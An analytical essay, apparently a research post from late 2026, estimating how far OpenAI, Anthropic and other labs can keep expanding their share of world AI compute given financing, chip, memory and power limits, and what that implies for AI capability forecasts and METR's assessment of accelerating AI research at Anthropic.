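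The labs would struggle to get enough new chips before they held all of the world's compute. If a lab quadruples its compute in a year while the world's total triples, the lab adds three times what it had and the world adds twice what it had, so the lab's share of new chips must be 1.5 times its share of existing ones. OpenAI and Anthropic would need 30% of all new compute in the first year of You's example and 95% in the fifth. The five labs, starting from 38% of existing compute, would need 57% of new compute in 2026, 76% in 2027 and slightly more than all of it in 2028. They could make up a small shortfall by taking over chips already in use, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

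### What would fourfold growth cost at the ceiling?

Once the labs use nearly all the compute they can get, they can quadruple their use only if the world's stock quadruples too. In the long run, the amount of compute added each year would also have to quadruple annually. Compute per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold (4 ÷ 1.3) every year. The table starts from capital spending of $1 trillion a year, roughly what You expects for the whole AI industry in 2027.

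| Growth in AI capex per year | Long-run growth in compute per year | Annual capex after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 times | $1 trillion |
| 1.7 times (the recent trend) | 2.2 times | $4.9 trillion |
| 2 times | 2.6 times | $8 trillion |
| 3.1 times | 4 times | $29 trillion |

The last figure is more than a quarter of the world's current annual output. The first year would be even harder than the table suggests, because the stock of compute has been tripling each year and would have to start quadrupling. New compute would have to grow 4.5-fold that year, and spending about 3.5-fold. You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

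The labs' compute would keep growing even if growth in spending slowed, because existing chips would keep running and the same money would buy better ones. If the world's stock of AI compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then stayed flat, the stock would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

Spending may already be heading for slower growth. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Spending would then grow by about 37%, roughly half the recent rate. But the companies have given only general guidance for 2027, such as Amazon's "meaningfully more", and they raised their 2026 plans substantially during the year.

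### Will two labs have most of the world's compute by 2028?

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks the headroom will run out sooner than You's example suggests. He predicted in the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. He argues that they can outbid other companies because they earn more from each chip. He says compute usually costs $10 to $15 million per megawatt each year, while Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt.

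Patel expects the world to add about 30 GW of AI capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the new compute in 2026 and will take 40 to 50% in 2027. The 2026 figure holds if each lab ends the year with about 6 GW, because together they started with 3.3 GW and would have added 8.7 GW. If each ends the year with only 5 GW, their combined share of the new capacity is 22%.

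Whether the two labs have a majority of the world's AI compute by the end of 2028 depends on their share of the compute added that year. Their share of the total is a weighted average of their shares of each year's new compute. If they took less than half of the new compute in every earlier year and take half in 2028, their share of the total will still be below half. More efficient chips give the latest year more weight, but they can't raise the average above the labs' highest yearly share.

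The table below uses Patel's forecasts for new capacity. It starts from 30 GW, Epoch AI's estimate for all the chips sold by the end of 2025. It assumes that the two labs had 18% of the compute then and take 30% of what is added in 2026 and 45% in 2027.

| Yearly improvement in new chips' compute per watt | Share of the total at the end of 2028, if the labs take 50% of that year's new compute | Share of the total, if they take 75% | Share of 2028's new compute needed for a majority |
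|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 76% |
| 1.4 times | 44% | 57% | 62% |
| 2 times | 46% | 63% | 56% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, since OpenAI's compute per watt rose about 1.4-fold in 2025. Patel's prediction is therefore possible, but the labs' share of new compute would have to keep rising, to more than 60% in 2028.

In the same interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, described a more extreme scenario in which the labs' recent growth continues and each triples its power capacity every year, from 6 GW at the end of 2026 to 18 GW in 2027 and 54 GW in 2028. This is implausible because the two labs would have to add 72 GW in 2028, slightly more than the whole world is expected to add. Dylan Patel called even 100 GW for the two labs "a very aggressive goal". He said that to get that much they would have to pay at least $25 million per megawatt, which comes to $2.5 trillion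 a year.

OpenAI's own plans were much smaller in April, when it told investors in a memo that it was planning for 30 GW by 2030, according to Kim. To get there from 1.9 GW in 2025, its power capacity would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year. If compute per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year, slightly slower than the world's did in the latest year. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* reports that the memo projected only 7 to 8 GW for Anthropic by the end of 2027, while Patel's figures imply about 17 GW for each lab by then. Both companies have signed more contracts since April, so the memo's figures are probably too low, but to reach Patel's, the labs would have to build much faster than OpenAI expected in April.

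### Can the labs and their suppliers raise the money?

The best evidence that money is not the immediate limit comes from Epoch AI's study of Anthropic, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centres. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt that investors had provided for the project.

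Other companies are borrowing most of this money, so Anthropic doesn't have to. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than 1 GW of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loans, and the lenders can claim the chips if it stops paying. Broadcom, which profits from selling TPUs, has promised to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT capacity, and Google covers part of the risk.

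Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection. They charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. The gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. Still, the unprotected loan suggests that lenders will take some direct risk on Anthropic for a higher return.

The method has worked in these deals, but at a much smaller scale than the forecasts require. The chips and buildings together cost about $45 billion per gigawatt, similar to an estimate of up to $50 billion from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, cited by The Information. If OpenAI and Anthropic add 22 GW in 2027, as Patel's figures imply, the equipment and buildings will cost about $1 trillion, or 20 times what Epoch AI found for Anthropic. Broadcom and its financial partners plan to support more than 20 GW for AI labs by the end of 2028, and Anthropic's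 $63 billion chip lease uses a similar guarantee. But Broadcom backed about 87% of the debt for the first chips, and it is unclear how many such guarantees Broadcom and Google can make before lenders doubt them.

#### The hyperscalers' cash

The hyperscalers have paid for most of the buildout so far, and their capital spending has caught up with the cash they earn. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, was growing about 23%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

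CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支* (2026) reports that capex at the four largest cloud companies rose 108% in the third quarter from a year earlier, while their operating cash flow rose only 10%. They spent about $25 billion more than they took in. Microsoft still covered its investment from its own cash flow, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

If Epoch AI's trends continued, outside money would have to pay for about 28% of the hyperscalers' capex one year after the crossover and 48% after two. These companies can probably raise a lot, since they are all profitable. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) notes that Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities when its free cash flow turned negative. But Meta's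 shares fell 7% after it reported those results, which Phillips takes as a sign that investors are becoming warier of spending on data centres.

Patel expects the industry to need about $5 trillion of debt to fund $11 trillion of capex from 2024 to 2029. He thinks borrowing on this scale will raise interest rates, and guesses they could reach 8%, up from the 5 to 6% Meta has recently paid. Higher rates might not deter a company that expects enormous returns from its chips, but they would be a bigger problem for neoclouds, which have no large advertising or retail business to pay for construction. The Information's argument that capital is now the main bottleneck draws partly on a panel of executives from three neoclouds, so it may apply less to Google or Amazon.

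#### The labs' revenue

These loans ultimately have to be repaid from revenue, which until recently was growing fast enough to support the labs' plans. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

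Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal expectations. Their combined revenue was therefore about $131 billion, 25% more than in the summer. At that pace, it would only about double in a year.

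Anthropic is in the stronger position. It had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter and a compute bill of $9.9 billion, according to Rijo. It then raised about $81 billion in its stock-market listing, enough to pay for roughly two years of compute at the third-quarter rate. But its compute spending has been growing faster than its revenue. Annualized revenue rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion three months later, a rate of 2.4-fold growth a year. If that continued while compute spending grew fourfold a year, the compute bill would exceed revenue in about a year. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

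OpenAI has less room to increase its spending. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, Forlini reports. That would last almost three years at the current rate, but less than one if its cash burn tripled along with its compute spending. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors are reluctant to give it more money. OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion, cut the target to $20 billion and was still struggling to reach it in December. OpenAI points out that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, and it plans its own stock-market listing in 2027.

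A slowdown at OpenAI alone could stop the two labs from outgrowing the industry. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with equal compute, and Anthropic's quadrupled while OpenAI's doubled, their total would triple. In You's example, that is no faster than the world's compute is growing. So although a lack of money seems unlikely to stop Anthropic in 2027, it could well prevent the two labs from quadrupling their combined compute again.

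### Chips, memory and power

With more money, the labs can get a larger share of the world's chips, but they can't quickly increase the total. Patel forecasts 30, 50 and 70 GW of new capacity in 2026, 2027 and 2028. If new chips' compute per watt improves 1.4-fold a year, the world's compute would grow about 2.4-fold in each of the first two years and 2.1-fold in the third. That is slower than the threefold growth in You's example, so the labs would reach the ceiling sooner and grow more slowly afterward.

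One constraint is the supply of machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch company ASML makes them with mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss, and Patel expects it to make about 100 a year by 2030. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host argued that such limits should not last. He estimated that $6 billion invested in chip factories can produce another gigawatt of chips every year, while each gigawatt brings in many times that much revenue. Patel agreed that the incentive is huge but said suppliers respond slowly, because each company in the chain has to be persuaded to expand. He doubts they will expand much faster in the next two years.

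Memory constrains cost as well as supply. PulseAugur's *epoch.ai* summarises an Epoch AI finding that memory rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. If memory keeps getting more expensive, compute per dollar may improve by less than 30% a year. With no improvement, the industry would have to quadruple its spending to quadruple its new compute.

Experts disagree about whether the United States can supply enough power. Patel argued earlier in 2026 that "scaling power in the US will not be a problem", according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of the interview. He pointed to gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* cites reports that developers are delaying or cancelling about half of the data centres due to open in the United States, partly because electrical components are scarce.

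The companies' spending suggests that delays are slowing construction but have not yet halved it. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned capex for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, but that is only 3% of its budget. Amazon's stored chips show that a shortage of power can delay even a company with plenty of money. Local opposition could make delays worse, and Patel mentions moves to restrict data centres or raise their costs in New York, Texas and Ohio.

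According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total capacity grew faster, by 3.2-fold in 2025. A lab that keeps growing at that rate can't rely on bigger sites alone. It also needs more large sites each year, each with its own power connection and permits.

### Compute that other companies have reserved

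You notes that other users have committed to much of the compute outside the labs through long-term contracts, so taking it over may be difficult and expensive. These contracts will matter less as the world's stock of compute grows. If the stock grows 2.5-fold to threefold a year, today's chips will provide only 11 to 16% of the total in two years, so the labs' future share depends mainly on who gets the new chips.

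Companies also reserve much of this capacity before anyone builds it. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of commitments for future purchases, according to Fitzgerald. These commitments cover several years and include energy and other items, and Google will rent some of the resulting capacity to Anthropic. But they show how much future supply Google controls and could keep for DeepMind, Search or its other cloud customers.

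Patel considers Meta and SpaceX unusual because they build large data centres without first finding a customer. They can compare what their own AI would earn with what a leading lab would pay. SpaceX has rented out much of its compute, and Patel thinks Meta could do the same. If a leading lab rented chips that Meta had been using to run its recommenders, the five labs' combined share would rise.

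To win these auctions, the labs need better models than their rivals. Any company can rent chips, download an open-weight model and sell access to it, and Patel says this already more than covers the cost of the compute. He argues that if safety rules or the labs' own caution delay their best models, the labs will earn less from each megawatt and lose some of their advantage over other bidders.

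## What does the split imply for forecasts of AI capability?

Many forecasts of AI capability start from how much compute the leading labs will have. While a lab's share of the world's compute is rising, its compute grows faster than the world total, so growth in the total understates how quickly the labs could advance in the next year or two. Once the share stops rising, the lab's compute can grow only as fast as the world's. In one published model, slower compute growth would delay some milestones by four to seven years. That model leaves out the possibility of AI speeding up AI research, which became a central question for forecasters in November 2026.

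### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses humans by the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, split the leading lab's growth into two factors:

growth of the lab's compute = growth of the world's compute × growth of the lab's share

Dean expected the world's compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and makers would produce 1.65 times as many. Dean thought the main limits on production would be memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory. The leading company's share would grow about 1.5-fold a year, from about 5% to about 20%, so its compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year (2.25 × 1.5).

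Dean then worked out how large a training run this compute would allow. In the forecast, the leading company trains a fictional model, Agent-1, from July 2025 to February 2026. The company has 9% of the world's 18 million H100e and uses 40% of its share, or about 650,000 H100e, for training. Running for eight months at 30% of peak 16-bit speed, those chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 200 times as many as GPT-4's training took.

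The table compares Dean's figures with Epoch AI's later estimates. Dean and Epoch AI define an H100e in nearly the same way. Dean's 2024 figures were estimates of the recent past, and the 2025 figures were forecasts.

| Measure | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million sold |
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold |
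| World growth in 2025 | 2.1 times | 3.0 times |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 460,000 H100e | 386,000 |
| Leading company, late 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's growth in 2025 | 3.5 times | 4.5 times |
| xAI, end of 2025 | About 1.5 million H100e | 0.6 million |
| Power for the world's AI chips, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |

Dean's forecast totals for 2025 were close, partly because Dean started from too high a figure for 2024 and expected too little growth, and these errors offset each other. Dean also assumed that the leading company's share would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year. OpenAI's share of all compute sold grew by that factor in 2025, from 5.8% to 8.7%. Both the world's compute and OpenAI's grew faster than Dean expected.

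Chipmakers had sold roughly 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026, already more than the 40 million that Dean forecast for the end of that year. If the amount of new compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million around September 2027, a few months earlier than Dean forecast.

The forecasts for xAI and for power were much worse. Dean accepted xAI's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. Dean also expected each H100e to need about 750 watts by 2025, including cooling, but the true average was about 1,500. Using Dean's figure to estimate how much compute a limited power supply could support would give an answer about twice too high.

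Dean's estimates of how the leading company uses its compute are also doubtful. Dean expected serving customers to take 30% of it in 2025, but OpenAI spent about half its compute budget that way. Dean's 40% for training runs looks much too high if it means the runs that produce released models, which took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A tenth of OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025 was about 90,000 H100e, a seventh of what Dean gave Agent-1. Dean's category also includes attempts that a lab never releases, which explains some of the difference.

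The scenario's compute figures were good, but its other predictions were less accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. The leading company had as much compute as Dean expected, so a chip shortage probably doesn't explain the slower progress.

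### When the labs' share stops rising

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, although there are few data on the leading labs' models since early 2025. The world's total AI compute has grown more slowly, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Some of the difference is because the leading labs' share of the total has grown, and labs can also train for longer or use more of their chips for a single run.

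None of these can continue indefinitely. At 4.5-fold growth a year, training compute increases 100-fold in about three years. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly chip sales have since 2024, the same increase would take five years.

Dean's forecast includes an even sharper slowdown after 2027. AI chips used only a small part of the most advanced chip factories' output in 2023, so makers could increase production by taking capacity from other products. Dean expected that to become harder and growth in chip production to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips still became 1.35 times as efficient each year, new compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and a 100-fold increase in training compute at that rate would take almost nine years. But chip production exceeded Dean's forecast in 2025, so the slowdown may come later.

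A lab could offset some of the slowdown by giving more of its research compute to final training runs. Doubling their share from 10% to 20% would increase their compute by as much as about nine months of 2.5-fold annual growth, but would leave less for the experiments that improve the next model.

### How much would slower growth delay AI?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay using time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The longest time horizon among AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

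In their model, time horizon depends on *effective compute*, which is training compute (C) multiplied by a factor for the quality of the software (A). Software improves through experiments, which need compute of their own (E):

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Software's percentage growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, where E is experimental compute and A is the level of software. The positive number λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The growth rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run software's growth rate is λ/β times that of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, training compute and software both grow more slowly when research compute does.

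The result is a simple rule:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

The growth rates here are continuous, so slowing from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, because the models in each family use nearly the same software. A single relationship between training compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they allowed for how well each model's size matched its training data. This result supports the rule, but it covers only two families, and the gains seemed to shrink slightly for the largest models.

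For their forecast, they used OpenAI's own spending projections from September 2025, which implied slower growth from about 2028. They found:

- AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.
- With 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.
- If the returns to compute diminish as the test hinted, even week-long tasks at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late, instead of two.

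Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so the rule can also convert the previous section's growth rates into doubling times.

| Growth in research compute per year | When it might apply | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
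| 4 times | A lab that keeps increasing its share | 6 months |
| 3.3 times | The trend from 2019 to 2025 | 7 months |
| 2.5 times | A constant share, with chip sales growing as they have since 2024 | 9 months |
| 1.8 times | First year of flat spending | 14 months |
| 1.5 times | Third year of flat spending | 21 months |

Running out of headroom would therefore cause only a mild slowdown if chip sales kept growing quickly. The long delays would occur only if spending slowed as well.

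Even then, the stock of chips would keep growing and labs could train new models with the compute they had, so Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Three years of flat spending would still increase the world's compute about fourfold. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, the time horizon would double twice in that time, compared with five doublings on the old trend.

The rule assumes that compute is the only limit on software progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers. In that version, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so including researchers makes little difference to the result. But they assumed that OpenAI's research staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. If AI can do the work of many more researchers, research labour could grow much faster, and the forecast delays would be too long.

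### Why a lab could advance faster than world totals suggest

A successful lab can rent chips that another company is already using, so it does not have to wait for new ones. Renting Colossus 1 increased Anthropic's compute by nearly a quarter of its end-of-2025 total without adding to the world's total.

A lab can also move its own chips from customers to research. Growth in its research compute then has three factors:

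research compute growth = world growth × growth of the lab's share × growth of the research share

If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and a lab's share of it rises from 10% to 13%, the lab's total compute grows 3.25-fold. If the share it uses for research also rises from 56% to 73%, as Anthropic's did between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, its research compute grows 4.2-fold.

How compute is divided among the labs matters for forecasts because the most advanced models come from one or two labs. When compute moves from a weaker lab to a stronger one, the five labs' combined total stays the same, but the stronger lab can train a larger model or run more experiments. Dean expected each of the two or three largest labs to have 15 to 20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, and a forecast based on the average lab would miss that concentration.

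These extra sources of growth are limited too. If a lab already gives 73% of its compute to research, shifting the rest would increase its research compute by at most 37%, and the lab would have to stop serving customers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published evidence that Anthropic's models were improving much faster than before, and that growth in training compute could not explain the speedup. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

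The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

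Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the newest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from 1.7 times to about 1.9. The data from public models alone could also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no lasting change in pace.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

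Outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is a judgement by people with unusually good access, so it deserves some weight, but it is much less certain than the 1.9-fold measurement.

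In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR's assessment is right. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. If training compute grows as before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. After allowing for researchers' need for compute to run experiments and for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra concludes that AI may be making researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

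### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a lab has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Some of the faster progress then comes from the added compute.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

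pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

"Labour" here means research work by people and AI together. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold increase as AI helping as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive in this sense:

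- If research compute stays the same, software progress becomes 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast.
- If the lab also quadruples its research compute, that adds a factor of 4^0.45 = 1.9.
- Together they make progress four times as fast.

If labour multiplies the pace by 2.1 and compute multiplies it by 1.9, labour accounts for 55% of the total effect and compute for 45%, measured in logarithms. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's direct help, 36% to research compute, and the remaining 20% to other factors.

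The division depends on whether Anthropic scaled up its research compute that much. If its researchers became four times as productive but it increased research compute only 1.5-fold, labour would account for 80% of the combined effect of labour and compute. That could happen if extra chips became much more expensive as Anthropic bought more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli accepts that extra compute probably gets more expensive. By Tadepalli's calculation, though, AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic did pay a premium for short-term compute in 2026.

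Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of how much research compute contributed to the acceleration in software progress. Its spending on compute for purposes other than serving customers, mostly research, rose 4.9-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Labs need more research compute every year just to keep progress steady, because ideas become harder to find, so only growth above the earlier trend can explain an acceleration. If the trend was threefold a year, Anthropic ended up with about 1.6 times as much research compute as the trend implied, which would make software progress 1.25 times as fast. If the trend was already fivefold, compute would explain none of the acceleration.

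The accounts don't settle which is closer. Anthropic's total compute spending grew nearly sixfold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025, but the 2024 split between research and customers is not public. The comparison also ends in June 2026, before another large rise in spending. Compute could therefore explain a substantial part of the acceleration, but Tadepalli's 45% share relies more on assumptions about how a rational lab would act than on evidence of Anthropic's actions.

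METR's conclusion about training compute does not counter the argument, because experiments use compute separate from training. The two sides may also disagree less than their percentages suggest. METR may have credited AI with the benefits of extra experiments because Anthropic would not have run them without AI.

The choice matters in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated its progress. As Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained earlier rate, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. It is less clear that Anthropic has met it if research compute caused much of the doubling.

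### Could a shortage of compute stop the acceleration?

The dispute over research compute also affects what to expect when the labs run out of headroom. If Tadepalli is right, faster research depends on adding experimental compute as AI improves, and a lab that could no longer add it would get the factor of 2.1 in the example instead of 4. Slower compute growth would then hold back software progress as well as the size of training runs.

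Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence rules out the strongest form of this concern. Some economists expected extra research labour to achieve little without faster growth in compute. Davidson assumes compute growth has not accelerated, so a doubling of progress contradicts that view. But Davidson still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later, and warns that some software improvements may only appear when labs train larger models.

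A twofold speed-up is little evidence of where that later limit lies. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a formula in which progress with fixed compute can never exceed about 30 times its current pace, however much labour AI provides. The table compares it with the formula Tadepalli uses. The calculation for Forethought's formula gives labour and compute equal weight, which puts the limit at 32.

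| Increase in research labour, with compute fixed | Pace of software progress, Tadepalli's formula | Pace of software progress, formula with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 45 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 times |

The formulas give similar results for the increases in labour that forecasters now discuss, and differ widely only for much larger increases. Data from Anthropic in 2026 can't show which formula is right.

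### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project's model measures progress in effective compute, which counts both better software and bigger training runs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain how they estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a lab would rather keep than its human software engineers. They originally relied on time horizons, but by August they preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate the gain. They count going from twice to three times normal speed as one doubling, because the gain over normal speed rises from 100% to 200%.

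The project's November forecasts changed because of evidence about the pace of research, not a new estimate of the chip supply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's doubling of progress with its 80% figure and concluded that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast. That put the real world about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the most optimistic of them gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

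If Tadepalli's argument is right, less of the speed-up comes directly from AI. If AI's direct help accounts for 44% of a doubling in the pace of progress, the pace without it would have been 1.56 times the old one, so that help makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. This does not necessarily mean that forecast dates should be later. As long as labs can keep adding research compute, overall progress is just as fast whichever input causes the speed-up.

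At the growth rates in the previous section, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach 80% of the world's compute between late 2028 and late 2030. If the project's forecast for 2027 is right, the two labs would automate AI research before they ran out of room to increase their share. If automation takes several years longer, they will have to do the remaining work while their compute grows more slowly, which could delay automation further.

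Members of the project also propose limiting research compute to slow AI down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that labs tell an independent auditor how they use their compute and limit the share that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable before the cap. Cutting that to 15% would leave less than a quarter of the research compute, and by Tadepalli's formula the company's software would improve about half as fast. If the explosion was otherwise a year away, halving the pace would add about a year, in line with their estimate.
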